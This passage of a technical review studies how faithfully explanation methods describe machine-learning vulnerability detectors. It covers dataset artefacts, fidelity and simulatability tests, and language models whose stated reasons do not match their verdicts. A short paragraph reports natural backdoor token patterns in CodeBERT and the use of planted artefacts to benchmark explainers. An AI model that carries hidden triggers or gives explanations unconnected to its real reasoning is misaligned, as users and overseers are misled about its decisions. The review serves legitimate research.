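The two studies differ on familiar repairs, however. VIPer's edits that eliminate a vulnerability include enlarging the buffer, which is often how overflows are repaired in SARD, but the detectors mostly failed to recognize that repair too. The detectors in Cheng and colleagues' study recognized most of the original patches, possibly because the original patched versions differ from the vulnerable ones in more than the repair, for example in the function's name, while VIPer changes only a number.

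Detectors for real code have the same difficulty. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme report that top-performing models with accuracies of up to 70% could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. For such models, an explanation's low coverage of the lines changed by the fix is not evidence against the explainer.

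### Renumbered variables

Cheng and colleagues accidentally found a clear artefact in DeepWukong's preprocessing, which replaces variable names with VAR1, VAR2 and so on. A fault gave the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. DeepWukong classified both versions correctly, but got both wrong when the researchers changed the order of the numbers.

The numbers have no meaning, so a faithful explanation of the original verdicts should have highlighted the VAR symbols. Checking for this would have been a good test of the explainers, but Cheng and colleagues report only the verdicts, and only for one pair of functions.

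### Names, print statements and dead code

Das and colleagues also tested for what they call spurious features by making edits that have no bearing on any flaw. For the two token detectors, they renamed identifiers or changed the indentation. For the graph detectors, they added a harmless statement at the start of every function, either `printf("");`, which adds nodes to the graph, or `if(0==1) return;`, which adds a control-flow branch that the program can never take.

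| Detector | Edit | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | new names | −68% | 0% |
| SySeVR | new names | −7% | −10% |
| ReVeal | empty `printf` | −3% | −18% |
| ReVeal | dead branch | −4% | −21% |
| DeepWukong | empty `printf` | −4% | −1% |
| DeepWukong | dead branch | −1% | −29% |

Indentation changed the results of both token detectors by less than 1%, and neither added statement had a noticeable effect on DeepDFA.

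Renaming barely changed how many vulnerable functions LineVul caught, so its precision must have fallen because it raised many more false alarms. It had probably learned to recognize safe code by its names. SARD would make this easy because some of its programs contain words such as "good".

The dead branch had the opposite effect and made two graph detectors miss flaws. Das and colleagues trace this to SARD, where the flaws in 326 source files are fixed by adding a condition that can never be true, such as `if(5!=5)`. The detectors may have learned to associate such branches with patched code. Grad-CAM's usual map for "vulnerable" would leave the branch blank, because the map omits evidence that lowers the score.

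### Coding style in real code

In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) made similar edits to Big-Vul. They treat coding style, naming and control-flow habits as confounders because these differ between software projects and can predict the label if some projects contribute more vulnerable functions than others. The table shows balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on vulnerable and on safe functions. Guessing gives 50%.

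| Detector | Original code | Google's code style | Variables renamed, comments removed | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 95% | 59% | 51% | 54% |
| LineVul | 93% | 59% | 50% | 52% |
| ReVeal | 64% | 64% | 62% | 51% |
| StackLSTM | 63% | 63% | 61% | 51% |
| CGIN | 62% | 63% | 58% | 59% |

CodeT5+ is a transformer, StackLSTM adds a stack-like memory to VulDeePecker, and CGIN is a graph network trained to ignore artefacts. The obfuscated code also contains unnecessary statements and rewritten numbers.

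Reformatting is the cleanest of these edits because it removes no useful information. Renaming removes some, as Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge, because a name like `len` carries information about the variable. Yet reformatting alone put the two transformers, which had been far ahead, behind the other three detectors.

To summarize such losses, Imgrund and colleagues define the confounding effect:

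`c = (Σ_a P(a) · M_a − M) / M`

M is the accuracy on the original code and M_a the accuracy after edit a. P(a) is the weight of that edit, estimated from a language model's score for how natural the edited code is. LineVul's accuracy was 93.1% on the original code and its weighted accuracy on the edited code was 58.7%, so c is (58.7 − 93.1)/93.1, or −37%. For ReVeal, c was about +1%.

LineVul's sensitivity to formatting may depend on its training data and on which aspects of formatting are changed. Das and colleagues found almost none, but they changed only the indentation and trained LineVul on SARD, where style probably varies much less than across Big-Vul's hundreds of projects. A detector can learn style as an artefact only if style predicts the label in its training data.

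Reformatting the training code in a single style raised LineVul's weighted accuracy to 67.5%. Its balanced accuracy on unseen functions from Chromium and Debian also rose, from 50% to 64%. These gains support the view that the original version had relied on style. Coca's robust training is similar, but it mainly edits names and program structure.

### Rankings that stay the same when the verdict changes

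Imgrund and colleagues also ranked the lines of known vulnerable functions, using first-layer attention for the transformers. When they applied Google's coding style, LineVul's balanced accuracy fell by 34 points, but the share of functions with a labelled line in the top five fell only from 69% to 63%. For CodeT5+, this share stayed at 72%. Ranking the lines at random would give 58%.

They suggest that CodeT5+ attends to the right code but draws the wrong conclusions from it. Alternatively, its ranking of lines may have little to do with its verdict. They trained one version of CodeT5+ on original code, one on reformatted code and one on code already split into tokens. On the original test code, their balanced accuracies were 95%, 83% and 60%, respectively. Yet in each of the five code styles tested, all three versions ranked a labelled line first in exactly the same share of functions.

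Different rankings are unlikely to produce the same share five times by chance. First-layer attention in these detectors therefore seems to come almost entirely from the input and pre-training. It may help a programmer find suspicious lines, but it can't explain why one version of a detector classifies a function correctly and another doesn't. This is some of the strongest evidence that a widely used explanation of vulnerability detectors is unfaithful, although it doesn't apply to attention from later layers.

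Their opening example shows why edits need to be small. LineVul correctly flagged a function in the PHP engine that converts a variable to a number without checking its type. But the top line in the attention ranking was a harmless one that fills a 3 × 3 matrix with zeros. Three tokens from that line, `float`, `{{` and `}}`, occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training data and only 67 safe ones, even though the data contained far more safe functions.

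After the researchers rewrote the matrix line, LineVul classified the function as safe. The explanation may have been faithful and exposed an artefact, but the rewrite also moved a line break elsewhere in the function, and formatting alone can change LineVul's prediction. To settle the question, they would have had to change only the matrix line.

### Properties that no line contains

Some of the evidence a detector uses may not be located in any particular part of the code. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier only on classic code metrics, such as a function's size or complexity. It did as well as leading language models of the time. When they changed a metric, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount.

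If a detector relies on the size of the code, each line contributes only a little to its prediction. A heatmap still has to divide the relevance among individual lines, and a programmer would look for the reason in whichever line happened to rank first.

### Retraining on nearly identical pairs

Cheng and colleagues also retrained detectors on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from SARD. They chose pairs with the same number of lines, so that the two versions differ mainly in the fixing lines and the detector has less opportunity to rely on other differences. They kept the detectors and flaw types for which the retrained version was about as accurate as the original, which left ReVeal, IVDetect and TokenLSTM. Then they explained both versions of each detector on the same kind of test data. The table gives results for the top seven nodes or tokens, with the value before retraining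 first.

| Detector | Explainer | Fidelity | Fixing-line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | DeepLIFT | 0.74 → 0.51 | 73% → 80% |
| ReVeal | GNN-LRP | 0.53 → 0.28 | 73% → 80% |
| ReVeal | Grad-CAM | 0.45 → 0.21 | 40% → 68% |
| ReVeal | PGExplainer | 0.42 → 0.11 | 65% → 50% |
| ReVeal | GNNExplainer | 0.31 → 0.14 | 57% → 56% |
| TokenLSTM | LRP | 0.76 → 0.50 | 23% → 29% |
| TokenLSTM | Gradient times input | 0.75 → 0.49 | 22% → 28% |
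| TokenLSTM | SHAP | 0.64 → 0.52 | 21% → 34% |
| TokenLSTM | LIME | 0.58 → 0.53 | 18% → 23% |
| TokenLSTM | DeepLIFT | 0.53 → 0.38 | 23% → 21% |

For IVDetect, the changes were smaller and mixed. Over all three detectors, coverage rose in 10 of 15 cases and fidelity fell in 13.

The researchers also blanked the labelled lines directly. Blanking the fixing lines lowered TokenLSTM's score by 0.53 before retraining and by 0.59 after. For IVDetect the effect rose from 0.21 to 0.30, but for ReVeal it fell from 0.18 to 0.15. Blanking the triggering lines had a much smaller effect on all of them, 0.14 at most. This fits the expectation that lines that also occur in patched code are of little use to a detector.

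The rise in coverage suggests that explanations can reflect a change in what a detector uses. The most striking rise was 28 points, for Grad-CAM on ReVeal. But ReVeal is the only detector for which direct blanking didn't confirm that the fixing lines had become more important, so the evidence is better for TokenLSTM, where both measures rose.

### Random edits away from the flaw

Cheng and colleagues also masked one to three randomly chosen tokens or nodes, 100 times for each function. Across the seven detectors, 43% to 90% of the edits that changed the verdict from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable" touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line. They conclude that code unrelated to the flaw can easily change a detector's verdict.

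The figures are less alarming than they look, because most random edits miss the flaw anyway. In a 40-line function with one node per line and three labelled lines, about 86% of such edits would touch no labelled line. In `save_record`, where 26 of the 59 tokens are on labelled lines, about 35% would. If verdicts changed regardless of where the edit fell, the share could lie anywhere in that range, depending on function length. A value of 0.57 might mean that edits to the flawed lines were especially likely to change the verdict.

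The share also doesn't show how often the edits changed the verdict. It would be 0.50 if two of 100 edits changed the verdict and one of those missed the flaw, and it would also be 0.50 if 60 edits changed the verdict and 30 of those missed it.

### Is fidelity unsuitable?

Cheng and colleagues conclude from these experiments that fidelity is not a suitable measure for explanations of vulnerability detectors, and that explainers that alter the input, such as GNNExplainer, are not suitable either. They argue that unrelated code can change a detector's prediction, so an explanation with high fidelity may have nothing to do with the flaw.

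That is a good reason not to use fidelity as a measure of veracity, but not a reason to reject it as a measure of faithfulness. If DeepWukong relies on the numbering of variables, an explanation that highlights VAR3 should have high fidelity and would show a developer what is wrong with the detector. Pintore and colleagues blamed the detectors for a similar mismatch.

Retraining doesn't settle this either, because it compares fidelity between two different detectors. Suppose the original detector relied on one telltale token, and removing that token lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.15. The retrained detector might rely on the buffer size, which appears in two fixing lines, and need only one of those lines, like detector B. An explainer that found only one line would then have a fidelity near zero.

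The TokenLSTM figures are consistent with something like this. Before retraining, removing LRP's seven tokens lowered the score by 0.76, while blanking all the fixing lines lowered it by 0.53, so the original detector seems to have depended heavily on a few tokens outside those lines. After retraining, removing LRP's tokens lowered the score by 0.50, less than the 0.59 from blanking the fixing lines. Fidelity may have fallen because retraining removed a shortcut, in which case the measure worked as it should.

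Detectors react unpredictably to damaged code, and this is still the stronger objection to fidelity. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously study whether the explanations accurately describe the detectors.

### Planted artefacts

Researchers can give an explainer a known target by planting an artefact, such as the never-executed loop in He and colleagues' trend-based tests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses planted artefacts to compare explainers on images.

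The tests by He and colleagues appear to be the only published example for vulnerability detectors. Nobody seems to have planted an artefact that is as hard to notice as the ones found in real datasets, such as a variable name spread over several lines.

Natural artefacts may be harder to find than planted ones. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) searched models of code for natural backdoors, which are token patterns that trigger a particular output although nobody planted them. In CodeBERT trained to detect defects, such a pattern triggered its output about 40% of the time, regardless of how the model was fine-tuned. The tokens worked only in certain combinations, so an explainer that tests one token at a time could miss them.

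### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two further checks in 2018 that test whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or one layer at a time. The second trains a network on shuffled labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), an explanation that stays the same after the weights change is probably generic and reveals nothing about how the model makes its predictions. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method for images, is the best-known method to fail the first check.

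No published study appears to have applied either check to a vulnerability detector. The closest result comes from the three versions of CodeT5+, whose explanations gave identical rankings even though the detectors differed.

Randomizing ReVeal's weights could also help explain why graph explainers tend to highlight root nodes. If the explainers still highlighted the root of ReVeal's graphs after randomization, the cause would be the shape of the graph or the explainer, not anything ReVeal had learned. If they no longer did, the trained detector might well be using the root.

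*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. Random relevance scores would pass both, because they change every time.

### Changing activations inside the network

Researchers can also change the network's intermediate activations without changing the code or the weights. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the copied activations carried enough information to change the decision.

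Al Atiiq and colleagues patched layers of a general-purpose language model that classifies functions. Patching any of the first ten layers flipped fewer than 20% of the classifications. From the results for later layers, they infer that the model computes its vulnerability classification around layer 14.

They also switched off whole layers. Without layer 10, the model detected only 19.3% of the vulnerable functions but still classified 96.9% of the safe ones as safe. They interpret this as a disproportionate loss of vulnerability detection. However, a model that labels nearly everything safe would produce the same two figures, so removing the layer may just have made the model default to "safe". Patching is less open to this objection because it inserts activations that the model produced for real code.

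These experiments trace a decision to a layer, not to a line of code. To connect the two, a researcher could copy activations between the vulnerable and patched versions of `save_record` at a single token, such as the 50 in line 5, and compare the effect with that token's relevance score. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published on a trained detector such as LineVul or ReVeal. Other work from 2026 intervenes on code models for different purposes. For example, *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* concerns writing code rather than detecting flaws in it.

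## Written explanations from language models

A language model can explain in words how lines of code cause a flaw, whereas a heatmap only highlights them. The text may read the same in all three of the following arrangements, but its connection to the verdict is very different in each. In some systems, one model classifies the function and also states its reasons. In others, a second model explains a warning from a separate tool. In the third arrangement, a language model first describes the code, and a trained detector takes the descriptions as input.

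### Ratings of models that explain their own verdicts

In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) asked four inexpensive commercial models to explain any flaw in a function and then classify it. One practitioner compared the explanations for 251 C, C++ and Python functions with the type of flaw, the affected lines and the patch, and scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for correctness and for comprehensiveness. Full marks for correctness required the right type, location and root cause. Full marks for comprehensiveness also required a way to exploit or repair the flaw.

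| Model | Flaws detected | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Explanations with 0 for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 1.956 | 1.928 | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5% | 1.954 | 1.814 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 90.7% | 1.862 | 1.846 | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 75.6% | 1.845 | 1.833 | 6.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.942 over the two criteria, and 93.6% of its explanations got full marks on both.

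Lira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality largely reflects detection quality, because the two GPT models did worse at both detecting flaws and explaining them. Four models are a small basis for this conclusion, and the GPT results fit it poorly. GPT-4.1 Mini missed 24% of the flaws and GPT-5 Mini only 9%, but nearly the same share of each model's explanations scored 0. An explanation that calls flawed code secure should score 0, so GPT-4.1 Mini should have had about 60 zeros in the sample instead of 17. Either the sample contained few of the flaws it missed, or the rater was lenient.

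All the functions in the study were vulnerable, so the ratings don't show what the models write about safe code. Lira and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the public reports of these flaws. A model that recognized a function could repeat the official description without analysing the code.

### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Studies that include patched functions report less favourable results. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 114 real flaws and their patched versions. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with one verified by human experts. By its judgements, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong cause. Experts who checked 400 of these judgements disagreed with 9% of those that found a wrong cause and 1.5% of those that found a right one. Correcting for both rates of disagreement would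 lower the 30.3% to about 29%.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported a vulnerability but attributed it to a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was an out-of-bounds read in a `strncpy` call, which the model described as good practice. A programmer who followed this explanation would probably repair the wrong line.

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in a structured record of the pointers, memory operations and state changes behind each verdict. Software then checked the records against the code, mostly with fixed rules. Errors were about as common with correct verdicts as with incorrect ones. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained a faulty state change, such as memory marked as freed by a call that doesn't free it. Some of the other errors may have been harmless, because the software also flags records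 that omit a memory operation unrelated to the flaw.

All three studies compare the stated reasons with the code, so they measure veracity. A wrong reason can still be faithful. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a function calls `cache_remove`, and an outdated comment beside the call suggests that the call removes the entry `e`. The model concluded that the call had freed `e` and that the next line used freed memory. The function actually frees `e` a few lines later and then reads its name, so the verdict of "vulnerable" was correct. The comment may have been what led the model to that verdict, in which case the explanation was faithful even though it misdescribed the program. A simple check would be to delete the comment and ask the model again.

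A model that recognizes a well-known flaw from its training data could write a correct analysis that did not affect its verdict.

### A second model explains the warning

*Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE, a plugin that uses GPT-4o to explain warnings from conventional tools. GPT-4o receives the code, the suspicious line, the tool's rule and message, and, where available, the path the data takes through the program. It adapts the explanation to the developer's level of experience.

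Four security trainers rated explanations of warnings from the rule-based tool Semgrep. They considered 90% of the explanations accurate but rated 35% poor for relevance, partly because the versions for different levels overlapped. The intended readers, developers with little security experience, did not take part, so the study did not test whether the explanations helped them understand or repair anything.

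The trainers also rated every explanation at least "good" for being "faithful", but Johnson and colleagues use that word to mean free of invented information. In their own review, they noticed that GPT-4o's explanations implied a flaw even when Semgrep's warning was a false alarm. The prompt was to explain "the vulnerability detected", which presupposes that there is one.

GPT-4o receives the rule that produced a Semgrep warning, but only a score from a neural detector. If the detector flagged `save_record` because of the name `status`, the artefact from the first section, a capable language model would still describe the overflow, and it would write much the same text for any detector that flagged the function. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can fail to match how the model decided, and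 can give users unjustified confidence.

### VulnLens: descriptions as input

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects text and verdict more directly. In its system, VulnLens, GPT-5.4 writes seven descriptions of each function, covering data flow, memory access, object lifetime, arithmetic, control flow, shared state and external resources. GPT-5.4 doesn't receive the label, and its instructions forbid words such as "vulnerable" and "safe". For a function that reads `edid_blob[s->reg]`, the memory-access description states that no visible check keeps `s->reg` within the array.

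A transformer with fixed weights converts the code and each description into vectors. VulnLens then adds the descriptions to the code one at a time by cross-attention, in which the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another:

`H_i = W_i · LayerNorm(H_(i−1) + Attention(H_(i−1), E_i, E_i)) + b_i`

H₀ holds the vectors of the code tokens, and E_i holds those of description i. LayerNorm rescales the vectors, and the model learns a separate W_i and b_i for each description. After the seventh step, VulnLens averages the vectors over all code tokens, adds the average of the original code vectors, and passes the sum to a linear classifier. The classifier can therefore still use the code directly if the descriptions don't help.

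Two reviewers checked 210 of GPT-5.4's descriptions and rated 97.6% and 99.5% of them fully correct. Trad and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 functions from PrimeVul and tested it on 526 others:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Code with its own descriptions | 77.2% |
| Trained and tested on code only | 69.9% |
| Trained with descriptions, tested without them | 67.1% |
| Trained with descriptions of other functions | 66.8% |

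The 7.3-point gain over the code-only version is good evidence that the descriptions help. The third row is harder to interpret because the detector's training data included no functions without descriptions. Deletion tests have a similar problem because they produce code unlike the training data.

Trad and colleagues always removed or exchanged all seven descriptions together, so the whole gain could come from one or two. They also didn't test whether the classifier uses the facts in a description. A researcher could test this on `save_record` by changing the buffer size in the memory description from 50 bytes to 100 and leaving the code unchanged. If the score stayed the same, the described size would probably not be the reason for the alarm.

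The factual accuracy of the descriptions may not matter much for detection. When a smaller model wrote them, the reviewers rated only 58% and 66% fully correct, yet F1 fell by at most 0.8 points. Trad and colleagues suggest that the descriptions overlap and that the detector learns to ignore unsupported details. But the detector might also rely on a cruder signal that inaccurate descriptions could still contain, such as how often they mention a missing check.

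The descriptions can't explain a verdict on their own, because GPT-5.4 writes them before the classifier reaches one. If someone retrained the classifier and its verdict changed, all seven descriptions would stay the same. VulnLens flagged 31.5% of the safe functions in the test as vulnerable, and a programmer who read the accurate descriptions of one of these functions would not learn what triggered the false alarm.

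### Predicting the model's other answers

Deletion tests need relevance scores, so they don't apply directly to written explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test that does. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The test has four steps:

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
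2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the similar case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

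`NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they add 6 of the 20 possible percentage points, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, using five predictors. The explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

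Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so an NSG below 100% doesn't always mean the explanation is flawed. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%, while the measured NSG was 36%.

Explanations from other models did almost as well, which is a more serious problem for a test of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. The small drop also means that a writer with no access to the model can achieve about nine tenths of the score, probably because large language models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. A small detector trained on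 noisy labels has less in common with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's explanations of the detector's predictions would probably do worse.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare kinds of explanation for questions about short English texts. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while reasons written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Hong and Roth also put relevance scores into words. Quoting the most relevant sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most relevant token barely helped. Having a language model rewrite the relevant passage as fluent prose raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Asking a language model to turn a heatmap into readable text may therefore lose much of the heatmap's information.

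The same idea works with edits to code. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that misstated the range of a function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. One possible explanation, that the parameter names had misled the model, predicts that neutral names would prevent the mistake. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

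### The prediction test on `save_record`

Suppose a detector flags `save_record`, and the written explanation is that line 7 copies 100 bytes into a 50-byte buffer. An observer uses this explanation to predict the verdict on four edited versions of the code. The first version restores a bounds check, `if (sizeof(source) <= 50)`, before the copy. Because `source` has 100 bytes, the copy no longer runs. The table compares the observer's predictions with the verdicts of two invented detectors.

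| Edit | Observer's prediction | Detector that understands the overflow | Detector that reacts to `status` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds check restored | safe | safe | vulnerable |
| Buffer enlarged to 100 bytes | safe | safe | vulnerable |
| Buffer reduced to 40 bytes | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| `status` renamed | vulnerable | vulnerable | safe |

The observer is right four times out of four about the first detector but only once about the second. An observer who knows C would probably make the same predictions without any explanation, so for the detector that reacts to `status`, accuracy is 25% with or without the explanation. The NSG is therefore 0, even though a human rater would have scored the explanation highly. An explanation that named `status` would raise accuracy to 100%, for an NSG of 1.

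For the detector that models the overflow correctly, the observer is already right every time without the explanation, so the formula divides zero by zero and the faithful explanation gets no credit. The test needs edits whose effect the observer can't guess from the code alone. Adding the bounds check would be such an edit if the detector compared the two sizes but ignored conditions, because it would still output "vulnerable". The explanation would then have misled the observer even though it gave the right numbers.

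Researchers can run a rough version of this test on existing pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. In a separate audit of 64 pairs with use-after-free flaws, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 called both versions vulnerable in 44% of pairs. In those pairs, if its explanation of the vulnerable version had named the flaw that the patch removes, an observer would have wrongly expected it to call the patched version safe. But GPT-5.5 identified the right type of flaw in only 16% of the vulnerable functions. If its explanation cited something the patch didn't change, calling both versions vulnerable was consistent with that explanation.
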